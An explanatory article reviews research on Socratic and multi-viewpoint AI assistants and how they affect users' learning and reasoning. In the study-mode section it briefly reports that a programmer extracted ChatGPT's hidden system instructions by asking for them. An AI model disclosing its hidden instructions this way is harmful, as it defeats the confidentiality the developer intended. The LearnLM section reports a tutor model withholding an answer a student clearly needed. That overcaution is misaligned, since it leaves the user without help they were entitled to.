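# Do AI assistants that ask questions or present several viewpoints improve users' reasoning?

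## Two ways of answering, and how their effect on reasoning is measured

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude usually reply to a question with an answer. Some instead withhold the answer and ask the user questions, as a tutor might, or set out several positions and leave the choice to the user. Developers and teachers who favour these approaches hope that users will do more of the thinking themselves and get better at it. Researchers can test whether that happens, though the result depends heavily on what they measure and what they compare these assistants with.

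### One request, three replies

Suppose a user has $10,000 in savings and owes $10,000 on a loan at 6% interest. The user asks an assistant whether to repay the loan early or put the savings into a share fund.

An *answer-first assistant* gives its answer or explanation straight away. It might recommend repaying the loan because that is certain to save about $600 in interest over the next year. The fund might gain $700 in a typical year, but lose $2,000 in a bad one.

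A *questioning assistant*, which many papers call Socratic, withholds or delays its answer and asks questions meant to make the user work it out. It might ask what the loan will cost over the next year. Once the user answers $600, it might ask what the fund would have to earn to match that, and then what the user would do if the fund fell by a fifth in the first few months. The user may well end up with the same advice, but will have done the arithmetic themselves.

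A *multi-viewpoint answer* sets out two or more positions, with the case for each. Suppose a user asks whether to use their savings to repay a loan or to invest. One position is to repay the loan, because a certain saving is worth more than a slightly larger gain that may not come. Another is to invest, because the money has decades to grow and recover from bad years. A third is to keep a good part of the money in cash, because someone who spends all their savings on the loan may have to borrow again, at a worse rate, when their car breaks down.

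An assistant that asks questions leaves the user to produce the reasoning, while one that presents several viewpoints supplies the reasoning and leaves the user to weigh it. Evidence that one approach helps is therefore not evidence that the other does.

### Questions that teach and questions that find out

Writers on education have never agreed on what "Socratic" means. Degen (2025), in *Resurrecting Socrates in the Age of AI*, a plan for a trial with student teachers in Germany, identifies four elements that the definitions share: someone guides the conversation; the two sides explore the matter together, whereas the older form was closer to cross-examination; the questions lead towards understanding without supplying it; and the person answers a series of them through reasoning or self-reflection. *Enhancing Critical Thinking in Education by means of a Socratic Chatbot* (2024) applies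 the idea to software, describing a shift from providing answers to asking questions that support the learner's thinking.

Degen also reproduces a list of six question types from a 1990 book by Richard Paul. In the loan example, an assistant using them would ask what the user means by a "safe" choice, what return they are assuming, what evidence supports that figure, what someone who disagrees would say, what would happen if the user lost their job, and whether repaying and investing are the only options. Asking what someone who disagrees would say introduces a second viewpoint, but the user has to come up with it.

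An assistant may instead ask a *clarifying question* because it needs a fact to answer well, such as whether the lender charges a fee for early repayment. *A Survey of Conversational Search* (2024) describes such questions as a way to help users restate what they want. Psychologists make the same distinction among questions people ask each other. In *Prosodic Cues Support Inferences About the Question's Pedagogical Intent*, Bascandziev, Shafto and Bonawitz (2025) separate pedagogical questions, which people ask in order to teach, from information-seeking ones. The wording often does not show which kind a question is. A parent who asks a child "Why did you put this here?" may want to know, or may want the child to notice something. "What rate do you pay on the loan?" is just as ambiguous, since the assistant may lack the number or may be prompting the user to notice that other uses of the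 money would have to earn more than 6%.

The labels are also confusing, because "Socratic" is used for two kinds of question. Paul's list includes "questions of clarification", which are Socratic because the person has to clarify their own thought. *Closing the Expression Gap in LLM Instructions via Socratic Questioning* (2025) uses the word for questions a model asks to find out what its user wants. Those questions may get people a better product, but a better product is little evidence that anyone reasons better afterwards.

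### Disagreement over values and over facts

The loan request raises three kinds of question. The interest bill is a matter of arithmetic. Whether shares will return more than 6% a year over the next decade is a factual question that nobody can answer yet. How much risk to accept for the chance of a gain depends on what the user cares about, so two sensible people with the same forecasts could choose differently.

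*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines a *correct* answer as one that people can conclusively verify, or one with which the overwhelming majority of people across various backgrounds would agree. A *reasonable* answer is one that has suggestive but inconclusive evidence behind it, or one with which a significant part of the population agrees. All the reasonable answers to a question *x* form its Overton window, *W*(*x*), named after the political term for the range of acceptable opinion. A fully multi-viewpoint answer covers everything in *W*(*x*) and nothing outside it.

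This works fairly well on questions of value. On questions of fact, the second half of the definition causes trouble because a belief can be popular and false. An assistant that chooses views by their popularity would present the false belief as a reasonable position. This is *false balance*, presenting positions as equally supported when the evidence favours one. Sorensen and colleagues recognise the danger and suggest stating how much support or certainty each position has.

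The reason people disagree about a question affects what a good reply looks like. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (Radharapu, Revel and colleagues, 2025) collects questions without consensus and sorts them by the source of the disagreement. Some are matters of taste (is live music more enjoyable than recorded music?), some involve conflicting moral principles or political outlooks, and some involve the limits of science (are there parallel universes?). The collection also asks whether Adam and Eve were real historical figures. This is a question of fact, and disagreement about it does not show that the evidence is evenly split.

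A longer list of positions can still leave out ones that people actually support. In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) propose testing whether an answer covers those positions. They give the example of whether a city should expand its car-free streets, where an answer might cover broad expansion, expansion with exemptions, and no change. In *Claude's Constitution*, the document in which the company Anthropic describes how its assistant should behave, Askell and Carlsmith write that Claude should try to represent several perspectives where there is "a lack of empirical or moral consensus" and stay factually accurate on politically sensitive topics.

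### What studies measure

*Assisted performance* is how well people do while the assistant is available, and *unassisted performance* is how well they do afterwards without it. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes a common design in which researchers observe people before they use AI, while they use it, and after they lose access to it.

The two measures can move in opposite directions. In an invented example, three groups of students practise money problems like the one about the loan. All three average 50% on a test beforehand, and a week later they take a test on new problems without AI.

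| How the group practised | Score during practice | Score a week later, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 60% | 65% |
| With an answer-first assistant | 85% | 55% |
| With a questioning assistant | 70% | 65% |

Compared with practice without AI, the answer-first assistant raises assisted performance by 25 points and lowers unassisted performance by 10. The students who used it still gained skill on average, going from 50% to 55%, but they gained less than they would have by practising without AI. In *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, which proposes a method for testing what people retain from AI fact-checking tools, Trattner (2026) stresses the difference between falling behind a comparison group and falling below one's own starting point.

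Degen's trial plan predicts a similar split: students will write lower-rated research questions with the Socratic tutor than with an ordinary chatbot, but will then do better when they have to write one on a new topic.

That second prediction concerns *transfer*, which means using what one has learned to solve new problems. A student who has practised with the 6% loan shows near transfer by working out whether to clear a credit card debt at 19% before adding to a savings account. Far transfer would be applying the same comparison between a certain saving and an uncertain gain to a choice between insulating a house and buying solar panels. Trattner adds an intermediate step, where the subject stays the same but the problem requires a different kind of evidence. A test that repeats the practised problem may measure only memory.

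When people judge claims, researchers usually score their accuracy and often ask how confident they are. Someone is well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the answers they give with 80% confidence are right. One way to combine accuracy and confidence is the Brier score, the average of (*p* − *Y*)², where *p* is the stated probability of being right and *Y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. A wrong answer scores 0.81 if given with 90% confidence and 0.36 if given with 60%. An assistant could therefore improve this score without changing accuracy, by making people less sure of their wrong answers.

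*Change of belief* is harder to interpret. If a question has a known answer, a move towards it is an improvement. But questions of value have no answer key, so researchers can't tell how well people reasoned just from whether they changed their minds. For these questions, researchers need another measure, such as whether people can state the case against their own view.

Studies also ask users how much they learned and how satisfied they were. These self-reports are easy to collect and bear on whether people will keep using the assistant, but they are weak evidence of ability. In *AI to Learn 2.0*, Shintani (2026) ranks the evidence that a person can do something, placing self-report just above no demonstration at all. Successfully explaining the central reasoning ranks higher, and applying the skill on a controlled task ranks highest. Preference and self-reported learning are also distinct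 measures. In *Exploring Conversational Design Choices in LLMs for Pedagogical Purposes*, Chen, Molnar and colleagues (2025) gave university instructors a questioning chatbot and an answer-giving one, and separately recorded how they rated each, which they preferred, and which they said had taught them something.

### How a trial isolates an effect

Researchers cannot observe the same student taking the same course both with and without an assistant, so trials compare groups of students. With *random assignment*, chance decides who goes into which group, so that the keenest students do not all end up in the same one.

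Suppose a university picks 100 of 200 students at random and offers them a questioning assistant. Only 40 use it. They are strong students who would have scored 70% on the exam without it, and the assistant raises their score to 80%. The other 60 ignore it and score 60%. The group offered the assistant averages 68%. The other group has the same mix of students and averages 64%. The difference of 4 points is the *intention-to-treat effect*, the average effect of offering a tool, whether or not people use it.

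Comparing the 40 users with the 60 non-users would give a gap of 20 points, but half of that gap existed before the assistant was introduced. If the offer has no effect on people who ignore it, dividing 4 points by the 40% who took it up gives the true gain among users, 10 points. A school deciding whether to buy the assistant will probably care more about the 4-point average gain across everyone offered it. Dropout raises a similar problem. Trattner's protocol counts everyone who entered the trial, including people who never return for the later test, because leaving them out can undo the balance created by random assignment.

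Tests differ in length and difficulty, so researchers often express effects in *standard deviations* (SD), which measure how widely scores are spread. If the exam scores have an SD of 20 points, the effect of the offer is 4 ÷ 20 = 0.2 SD. If the scores also follow a bell curve, that would move a student from the middle of the group to about the 58th percentile. The users' gain of 10 points is 0.5 SD, which would move the same student to about the 69th percentile.

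Schools can rarely give an assistant to half a class and keep it from the other half, because classmates talk and share screens. They tend to use *cluster assignment* instead, which randomly assigns whole classes or schools. This makes the results less precise, since students with the same teacher resemble one another. For example, a trial might have 20 classes of 25 students, with a fifth of the variation in scores lying between classes. The usual correction divides the 500 students by 1 + (25 − 1) × 0.2 = 5.8, so the trial provides about as much information as one that assigned 86 students individually.

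An assistant's measured effect can depend on the comparison group. In the invented table, the questioning assistant raises later scores by 10 points compared with the answer-first assistant, but does not raise them compared with practice without AI. A teacher whose students already use an ordinary chatbot every evening needs the first comparison, while one who could set exercises on paper needs the second. "No AI" can itself mean either practice without AI or no extra practice. Trattner gives a made-up case in which people later judge 70% of claims correctly after practising with AI, 70% after practising without it, and 60% after no extra practice. The AI has taught them something, but no more than ordinary practice would have.

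To test whether the way an AI replies affects users' reasoning, researchers need to compare two versions of the same AI that differ only in how they reply. Trattner proposes comparing a version that answers first with one that shows the evidence, requires an initial judgement from the user, and then gives the same answer and explanation. Many comparisons are less controlled. Chen and colleagues built their questioning chatbot by further training one of Meta's Llama models but used ChatGPT for the chatbot that gave answers, so the two differed in their underlying model as well as in how they replied.

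The evidence must show whether asking questions or presenting several viewpoints leaves particular people better able to solve new problems or judge new claims without the assistant than a stated alternative would have. The answer may vary with the person and the subject. Being asked what a loan costs may affect an accountant and a first-time borrower very differently, and a method that works for interest rates may do nothing for an argument about car-free streets. One of the two behaviours may also help where the other does not.

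## Why questions and opposing arguments might help, and when they might not

Most of the reasons to expect questions and opposing arguments to help come from research done before chatbots. Psychologists found that people remember more after recalling a passage than after rereading it, understand more when they explain a text to themselves, and judge evidence more fairly after imagining that it had shown the opposite. The same research gives reasons to doubt that an assistant's questions and opposing arguments will help, since beginners can think about only a few new things at once and people tend to find fault with evidence they dislike.

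### Why answering might teach more than reading

*Retrieval practice* means recalling something from memory instead of looking at it again. In a 2006 experiment, Henry Roediger and Jeffrey Karpicke had students read a short passage and then either reread it or write down as much as they could remember. Five minutes later, the students who had reread the passage recalled 81% of its ideas, against 75% for those who had practised recall. A week later, the rereading group recalled 42% and the recall group 56%. An assistant that asks questions might help in a similar way, by making users recall what they already know before it tells them more. If so, a test straight after the session could miss the benefit, or even favour an assistant that gives the answer first.

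*Self-explanation* means working out for oneself why each line of a text or solution follows from the last. In 1989 the psychologist Michelene Chi and colleagues studied how students learn from worked examples. VanLehn's *What Do Human Tutors Do?* reports that students who explain each line thoroughly learn well from them. The students who learned most also noticed their own confusion more often. 45% of their remarks about how well they understood were negative, compared with 15% among those who learned least.

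That comparison cannot show that explaining caused the learning, because able students may both explain more and learn more. An experiment from 1994 is better evidence. Chi and colleagues asked 14 eighth-grade pupils to explain each line of a passage on blood circulation, and 10 others to read the passage twice. The pupils who explained learned more.

Chi later ranked study activities by how much they demand of the learner. VanLehn (2012), in *Intelligent tutoring systems (ITS) for online learning*, gives the order from least to most demanding as reading a text, highlighting it, answering questions about it, and discussing the questions with a tutor or fellow student. On this view, an assistant that gives the answer first keeps its user at the least demanding level unless the user does something with the answer. The step from answering questions alone to discussing them with a tutor matters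 most for assistants that ask questions, but it has the weakest support.

Asher, Cao and Carvalho (2026) argue in *Turning Errors into Successes* that people learn best by trying a problem, getting it wrong and then receiving feedback, because the mistake shows them which part of the feedback they need. This is a more specific reason to expect questions to help, since a tutor that responds to a mistake with a smaller question gives the student another problem to try and get feedback on. They add that correcting a mistake may also build confidence.

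### Why hearing the other side might improve judgement

The best-known argument for hearing opposing views comes from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill argued that an unpopular opinion may be true, or may contain part of the truth that the popular one lacks. Even if the popular opinion is entirely right, he argued, people who have never heard anyone challenge it do not know the grounds for it. He wanted them to hear objections from people who believe them and will defend them as well as they can. He made an exception for mathematics, where he thought all the argument was on one side.

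In 1984, Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston came closer than Mill to testing whether hearing objections makes people better judges, with two experiments on *considering the opposite*. In one, people with firm views on the death penalty read studies for and against its power to deter crime. The researchers asked some of them to be as fair and unbiased as possible, and others to check at each step whether they would have rated a study the same way if it had reached the opposite result. The second instruction reduced bias more. Asking for fairness probably does little for people who already think they are being fair, whereas the check gives them a specific task.

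Listing opposing arguments can also reduce bias in numerical estimates. People who see a figure before making an estimate tend to stay too close to it, a bias called anchoring. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer found that such a figure influenced experts' estimates less if the experts first listed arguments against it.

In the anchoring study, people had to come up with the opposing arguments themselves, which is closer to an assistant asking "What would someone who disagrees say?" than to one listing the objections. Lord, Lepper and Preston also tried materials that drew people's attention to the opposite possibility without telling them to consider it, and these too worked better than asking people to be fair. So there is some support for both asking questions and presenting opposing views, though it is more direct for asking.

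### How much a beginner can take in

The best-known case against leaving learners to work things out is *Why Minimal Guidance During Instruction Does Not Work* (Kirschner, Sweller and Clark, 2006). It starts from the limits of working memory, which holds whatever a person is consciously thinking about. Working memory can hold perhaps four to seven new items, and people may be able to work on only two or three at a time. They lose almost all of these items within 30 seconds unless they rehearse them. These limits don't apply to familiar material, which people can bring back from long-term memory in large pieces. Expert chess players, for example, can reproduce a position from a real game after a brief look, but do no better than novices when the pieces are placed at random.

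Suppose the assistant asks a first-time borrower what the share fund would have to earn to match repaying a 6% loan. The borrower has to keep in mind the debt, the rate and the idea that avoiding interest is a kind of return, while working out how they connect. Kirschner and colleagues argue that this search uses up the mental capacity needed for learning, so people can search for a long time and remember little of it afterwards. An accountant sees a single familiar comparison and has capacity to spare. Kirschner and colleagues therefore expect the advantage of guidance to shrink once learners know enough to guide themselves.

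They also dispute the idea that people must find part of an answer themselves to build their own understanding. They argue that learners have to build it either way, and that full information helps them build it more accurately. Roediger and Karpicke's findings on retrieval practice are compatible with this, because their students had read the whole passage before they tried to recall it. Both sets of findings are consistent with explaining first and asking questions afterwards.

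Kirschner and colleagues mainly criticized teaching in which students discover scientific principles or medical solutions largely by themselves. A tutor who breaks a problem into small questions gives a good deal of guidance. Their argument applies most strongly to an assistant that misjudges what its user knows. Asher and colleagues similarly warn that a tutor who misjudges a student may replace one question the student can't answer with several.

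Kenneth Koedinger and Vincent Aleven, who study tutoring software, call the choice between giving and withholding help the *assistance dilemma*. Learners can get stuck without enough help, but too much leaves them with nothing to do. *Assistance dilemma*, a page from the Pittsburgh research centre LearnLab, proposes that researchers look for the best level of help for a given goal and state of knowledge, instead of asking whether giving or withholding help is right. That is sensible, but the theory is useful only when someone states the right level in advance. Otherwise, any failure of a questioning assistant can be blamed on the wrong amount of help, which makes the theory hard to refute.

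### Tutors who asked and tutors who explained

Researchers compared Socratic and didactic tutoring well before language models. In *A Comparative Evaluation of Socratic versus Didactic Tutoring*, Rosé, Moore and colleagues (2001) randomly assigned 20 university students to learn basic electricity in one of these styles. The same human tutor taught both groups by typing. A common mistake was trying to measure a voltage across a closed switch. In the Socratic style, the tutor asked whether a switch was a source of current, then whether it used any up, to lead the student to see that there was no voltage to measure. In the didactic style, the tutor explained this first and then asked where the student could attach the leads. The tutor still asked questions in the didactic style, but only about 70% as many open-ended ones.

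The Socratic group's average score rose from 10.4 to 27.5, and the didactic group's from 14.3 to 25.5. Rosé and colleagues put the difference in gains at one standard deviation, which is very large. Both groups spent a little over three hours on the course, so time does not explain the difference. However, with so few students, the result was not statistically significant by the usual standard. The Socratic group also happened to have scores about 200 points higher on the SAT, the American university admissions test. When the researchers adjusted for SAT scores among the 17 students who had them, the remaining difference could easily have been due to chance.

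*When Are Tutorial Dialogues More Effective Than Reading?* (VanLehn, Graesser and colleagues, 2007) begins by reviewing earlier studies. Tutored students usually learned more than comparison groups that only read, watched or listened, but usually no more than groups that also answered questions or solved problems. In one study of the second type, Chi and colleagues trained tutors to prompt students instead of explaining. These students did most of the talking but learned no more than students whose tutors taught naturally. In one exception to the overall pattern, students who only watched a computer tutor give a lecture learned as much as students who worked with the tutor. Students whose lecture also contained searching questions learned more than the tutored students, though the questions may have added some content of their own.

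VanLehn and colleagues then ran seven experiments on physics tutoring. In a typical problem, students had to say whether a light car or a massive truck experiences the greater force when they collide head-on. (The forces are equal, but many students choose one or the other.) In the main comparison, students first wrote an answer. Some then discussed it with a human tutor or with one of two computer tutors, which drew out missing points through questions. Others read a short text on the same points and revised their answer. This was a demanding test of tutoring because the readers had also tried the problem first.

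Students who had already taken college physics learned about the same amount from dialogue and text. But LearnLab's *Interaction plateau* reports that the groups that wrote answers all finished about one standard deviation ahead of students who only read a textbook. Most of the benefit seems to have come from having to answer rather than from the conversation that followed.

The exception was students who had not taken college physics but studied material meant for those who had. In one experiment, students tutored by a human scored higher than those who read the text, by 0.80 SD when the tutoring was typed and 1.64 SD when it was spoken. The typed sessions took nearly two and a half times as long as the text, even excluding the wait for the tutor's replies, and the spoken sessions took about twice as long. VanLehn and colleagues argue that the extra time can't explain the success of spoken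 tutoring because the difference in time was not statistically significant, but a doubling is too large to dismiss for that reason.

In the next experiment, with 84 beginners and a shorter course, the groups did not differ reliably overall. Among students who scored low beforehand, those who spoke with a human tutor outscored those who read the text by 0.69 SD, though that comparison involved only 20 people. Neither computer tutor reliably outperformed the text for these students. When the researchers rewrote the material for beginners, the advantage of dialogue disappeared.

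VanLehn's slides also reproduce the averages from a 2011 review of tutoring research. The review covered three types of software: programs that respond only to a final answer, programs that respond to each step of a solution, and programs that can also discuss the reasoning behind a step. The last type is closest to an AI assistant that asks questions.

| Comparison | Number of effects | Average difference |
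|---|---|---|
| Feedback on answers vs no tutoring | 165 | 0.31 SD |
| Feedback on steps vs no tutoring | 28 | 0.76 SD |
| Discussion of reasoning vs no tutoring | 26 | 0.40 SD |
| Human tutor vs no tutoring | 10 | 0.79 SD |
| Discussion of reasoning vs feedback on steps | 11 | 0.16 SD |
| Human tutor vs feedback on steps | 10 | 0.21 SD |
| Human tutor vs discussion of reasoning | 5 | −0.12 SD |

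The comparisons with no tutoring come from different sets of studies, so the table does not show that discussing reasoning is worse than giving feedback on steps. Discussion did slightly better in the direct comparison, but none of the 11 results was statistically reliable. VanLehn suggests that learning improves as tutoring moves from final answers to individual steps and then levels off, a pattern called the *interaction plateau*.

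Even good human tutors rarely teach the way Socrates did. In *What Do Human Tutors Do?*, VanLehn reviews many studies of tutoring sessions and finds that tutors seldom know which false beliefs a student holds or lead students to see that their answer has an absurd consequence. However, experienced tutors leave more of the work to the student than novices do. Novices sometimes prompt so much that students make fewer errors but also learn less.

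The designers of all this software had to know the steps of a good answer in advance, a limitation that language models may remove. VanLehn's slides contrast an essay on why the sky is blue, which a program can check for the right physics, with one on why the blues are popular, where it could help only with things like spelling. The older results therefore provide a good deal of evidence about whether questioning helps people learn topics such as voltage and collisions, but very little about whether it helps them think through a choice or a political argument.

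### Whether mixed evidence hardens views

Presenting several viewpoints could also drive users who disagree further apart, if people usually respond to mixed evidence as students did in a 1979 experiment. Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave 48 Stanford students two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it does not. Half the students supported the death penalty and half opposed it. Each side judged the study it agreed with to be better done and more convincing, which the researchers called *biased assimilation*, and reported holding its original view more strongly afterwards.

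Later studies support biased assimilation more strongly than polarization. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) again found substantial biased assimilation, and again found that people reported moving apart on the death penalty. But self-reports are a poor measure of how far views have moved, since people may be describing how strongly they feel. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, concluded that people infrequently become more extreme after reading mixed evidence.

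The 1979 experiment also had no comparison group that saw different evidence. Guess and Coppock (2018) added this comparison in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* They reused the death penalty materials but randomly assigned people to read two studies in favour of deterrence, two against, one of each, or some combination with inconclusive results. They ran similar experiments on the minimum wage and on gun control, the latter with 2,122 participants. According to the article's *Errata*, the death penalty experiment had 686 participants and the minimum wage experiment had 1,169.

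People moved towards the evidence they read, even when they disagreed with it. Reading two studies that supported the death penalty's deterrent effect, instead of two against it, raised belief in deterrence by about one point on a seven-point scale among both supporters and opponents of the penalty. Support for the penalty itself changed less, by 0.68 points among supporters and 0.23 among opponents. Across the three experiments, 23 of 24 estimated effects were in the direction of the evidence.

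Guess and Coppock also applied Lord, Ross and Lepper's analysis to the people who had read one study on each side, and got much the same result as in 1979. The original data were therefore sound, but they did not show that reading the evidence had hardened anyone's views. A few people may still have reacted against what they read, since average effects can hide this, and a heated argument might be more likely to harden views than a quiet survey. But when an assistant calmly sets out two cases, hardened views seem a smaller risk than users giving too little weight to the stronger case.

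### What equal weight does to a belief

A calculation with invented figures shows how much false balance can matter. Suppose someone asks an assistant whether a food supplement prevents colds. The evidence for it is a small survey in which users reported fewer colds, a result 1.5 times as likely if the supplement works as if it doesn't. The evidence against it is a set of large trials that found no benefit, a result 12 times as likely if the supplement doesn't work as if it does. Suppose also that the two pieces of evidence are independent.

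Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, is simplest with odds:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × strength of the case for ÷ strength of the case against

A listener who starts at 40% has odds of 40 to 60, or 0.667. Weighting each case by its evidence gives 0.667 × 1.5 ÷ 12 = 0.083, or a probability of about 8%. If the assistant presents the cases as equally strong and the listener believes it, the cases cancel out and the listener stays at 40%.

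| Belief beforehand that it works | After the stronger case alone | After both, weighted by evidence | After both, weighted equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 1% | 10% |
| 40% | 5% | 8% | 40% |
| 80% | 25% | 33% | 80% |

Including the weaker case does little harm alone. For the listener who started at 40%, it raises the final figure from 5% to 8%, while giving it equal weight raises the figure to 40%. False balance leaves people where they began, so it does the most harm to those who began furthest from the truth. An assistant can mention the minority view and avoid most of this harm by saying how strong the evidence for each side is, as Sorensen and colleagues recommend.

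The same arithmetic shows how biased assimilation could move people's beliefs further apart. Suppose the listener who began at 80% swaps the weights, treating the survey as the stronger evidence. Their odds go from 4 to 4 × 12 ÷ 1.5 = 32, or about 97%, while a sceptic who began at 10% and weighs the evidence correctly drops to about 1%. Guess and Coppock note that Bayes' rule allows for this when people disagree about what the evidence means, but their participants, on average, did not respond this way.

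None of this applies directly to questions of value, where giving two reasonable positions equal space need not mislead anyone.

### What experiments with AI assistants should find

If the older research carries over, people who use an assistant that asks questions should do better on later tests without AI than people who use one that gives the answer first, especially if the second group only reads the answers. The advantage should be small or absent compared with exercises that include feedback, or with an assistant that asks users for an attempt and then explains. During practice, users who get the answer first could easily score higher.

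Questions should most help people who know enough to answer them but would struggle to learn from an explanation alone. Complete beginners should do better if the assistant explains first or breaks the problem into small steps than if it opens with broad questions. Experts should gain little. Questions should work best on problems with several steps and a known answer, such as comparing a loan with an investment. There is less reason to expect users to improve on problems unlike those they practised. In VanLehn and colleagues' experiment with 84 beginners, no form of tutoring reliably beat reading the text on such problems.

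Answers that present several viewpoints should help most when a user has heard only one side of a factual question and the other side has better evidence, but only if the answer makes that difference in evidence clear. Asking users to come up with the opposing case themselves should reduce bias more than telling them to be fair, but it may fail when they know too little about the subject to think of a good objection.

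The main drawback of questioning is probably that it takes longer. Before running their experiment, Asher and colleagues predicted that Socratic tutoring would take much longer than giving explanations, without teaching more. The comparison also depends on whether a trial fixes the number of problems or the study time. If questioning doubles the time per problem, a student completes 6 problems in an hour instead of 12. A trial that sets everyone 12 problems then gives the questioning group an extra hour of study, while one that gives everyone an hour halves that group's practice. Questioning might therefore do better than explanation in the first trial but worse in the second, and the second is the relevant one for a student who has only an hour to study.

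## How assistants are prompted and trained to ask questions

Developers can get a language model to ask questions by giving it written instructions, training it further on example conversations, or having it tutor simulated students and rewarding it when they do well. Each method has to counteract the model's earlier training, which mostly favoured immediate answers. Developers have become fairly good at getting an AI tutor to hold back an answer, but they have much less evidence that it asks questions at the right moment, or that students learn more when it does.

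### Written instructions: ChatGPT's study mode

The cheapest way to make an assistant ask questions is with *system instructions*, text that the developer places before the conversation and that takes priority over what the user types. OpenAI used them to build study mode, a ChatGPT setting it released in July 2025. According to OpenAI's *Introducing study mode* (2025), the company wrote the instructions with teachers, scientists and experts in pedagogy so that the model would encourage active participation and curiosity, avoid overloading students, prompt them to reflect on their own understanding, and give them usable feedback.

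OpenAI did not publish the wording, but Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, asked ChatGPT for it in several ways and got the same text each time, so it is probably genuine. According to this text, the model should first ask about the user's goals and school level, and explain things at a 10th-grade level if the user doesn't say. It should then build on what the user knows, guide them with "questions, hints, and small steps", and check after hard parts that the user can restate or use the idea. The most emphatic rule, written in capitals, is not to do the user's work for them.

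OpenAI also tells the model to mix explanations with its questions in study mode. Someone who asks what compound interest is could get a short explanation and then a question, while someone who pastes in a homework problem about a loan should get help working it out but not the answer. The opening question about school level is a clarifying question, but its purpose is to help the model match its later teaching questions to the user's level.

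OpenAI used instructions for study mode because it could change them quickly in response to students' feedback, and accepted that the model would behave inconsistently and make some mistakes. It planned to train the behaviour into its main models once it had learned what worked. Users can switch study mode off mid-conversation, so it does little to stop a student who just wants the answer. At the launch, a member of the product team said OpenAI wanted the mode to be "learner-led" (Education Week, 2025).

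Instructions can easily make a model ask more questions, but they are less effective at teaching it when to ask. In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) took emotional support conversations between two people and had GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, write the supporter's next message at each point. The human supporters asked follow-up questions in 28% of their messages, and the model did so in 11%. When told to ask questions where they would help, the model asked them in 42% of its messages.

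They also measured whether the model asked questions at the same points as the human, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The instruction raised agreement on follow-up questions from 0.12 to 0.26, not far below the 0.36 between two humans. Agreement on clarifying questions stayed at about zero. Newer models follow instructions better than GPT-3.5 did, so the exact figures are out of date.

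### Training on tutoring conversations

*Fine-tuning* means training a model further on examples of the behaviour a developer wants. Public transcripts of good tutoring are scarce, so researchers often have other models write the examples. Liu, Huang and colleagues produced 35,000 conversations about primary-school mathematics this way in *SocraticLM*. GPT-4 played a teacher, a student, and a "dean" who checked the teacher's messages before the student saw them.

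In one problem, Julie read 12 pages of a book yesterday and twice as many today. The teacher asks how many pages she read today, and the student wrongly answers 12. The teacher's draft reply points out that Julie read twice as many today and asks for 12 times 2. The dean changes the question to how many pages she would have read today, so the student has to turn "twice as many" into a multiplication.

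Liu and colleagues had GPT-4 play six types of student, five with a particular weakness, such as calculation or understanding the problem, and one with none. They then fine-tuned a small open model on the conversations, and it beat GPT-4 by more than 12% on their own measure of teaching quality. That measure covers only what the tutor says, not what a student learns.

Essays are harder to tutor because they have no answer key. *Maike* (Favero, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot that picks out the claims and evidence in a student's essay, finds a weak point and asks about it. In the paper's example, a student argues that social media can improve critical thinking because some users write long posts. The chatbot asks how anyone could tell that these users are thinking critically and not just sharing strong opinions. The student suggests looking for facts or more than one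 side of the issue, and revises the essay.

Favero and colleagues built the conversational part of their system by fine-tuning small versions of Meta's Llama 2 on material meant to encourage critical thinking and the exploration of several viewpoints. They report that the resulting chatbot prompted more reflection than standard chatbots, but they tested it only on simulated students, and classroom studies are still to come.

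For *Beyond Direct Answering*, Wang et al. (2026) collected 10,512 questions that pupils aged 8 to 12 at 14 Chinese primary schools had typed into a question-answering service. Only a small part of this material became tutoring data. Their fine-tuning set has 797 conversations, of which 395 come from real records and 402 are synthetic. Because the service answered pupils straight away, its records show what children ask after getting an answer, but not what they do when a tutor withholds one.

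Google's LearnLM team talked to schools and software companies and concluded that no single teaching style would suit them all. It therefore trained a version of the company's Gemini model to follow whatever teaching instructions a developer writes (*LearnLM*, 2024). Each training conversation starts with an instruction describing how the tutor behaves in that conversation. These instructions have to be specific, because a model learns to ignore an instruction that doesn't help it predict the tutor's messages.

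The team also had people rate the model's replies by how well they followed the instruction, and trained the model to produce replies that would get high ratings. This worked much better than training on examples alone. Ratings therefore don't have to discourage questions, because a rater who knows that the tutor should not reveal the answer can mark down a reply that does. Because the teaching style depends on the instruction, Google could mix this material into Gemini's general training without making the model act as a tutor in every conversation.

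To test LearnLM, educators played students in 49 scenarios and other educators compared the transcripts. These reviewers preferred LearnLM to the Gemini model it came from, but the educators who had played students showed no substantial preference. One of them found LearnLM "too reticent" when a student clearly needed an answer. The team says it is unclear how well such ratings predict learning.

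### Rewarding a tutor when its student succeeds

In *reinforcement learning*, a model tries different behaviours, receives a numerical reward for each, and becomes more likely to repeat those that scored well. Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, trained a tutor this way without human ratings. The tutor was a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, and another small model, Llama 3.1 8B, played the student. Their conversations covered 10,000 mathematics problems that the student model could solve alone between 1% and 60% of the time. For each problem, the tutor held eight conversations of up to 16 messages and learned from the differences in reward between them.

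The reward for a whole conversation is

*r* = *r*_sol + (*r*_ped − 1) × λ

Here *r*_sol is the share of correct answers the student model gives when it tries the problem several times after the conversation. The value of *r*_ped is 1 if every check by a judging model accepts the conversation, and 0 if any check rejects it. The checks cover whether the tutor gave away the answer and whether its guidance was helpful. The researchers choose λ, the penalty for a rejected conversation.

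Suppose a student solves a problem 90% of the time after the tutor states the answer, and 60% of the time after hints that pass the checks. With λ = 0, stating the answer earns a reward of 0.9 and hinting earns 0.6, so the tutor learns to state the answer. With λ = 0.75, stating the answer earns 0.9 − 0.75 = 0.15, while hinting earns 0.6. In this example, hinting earns the higher reward whenever λ is above 0.3.

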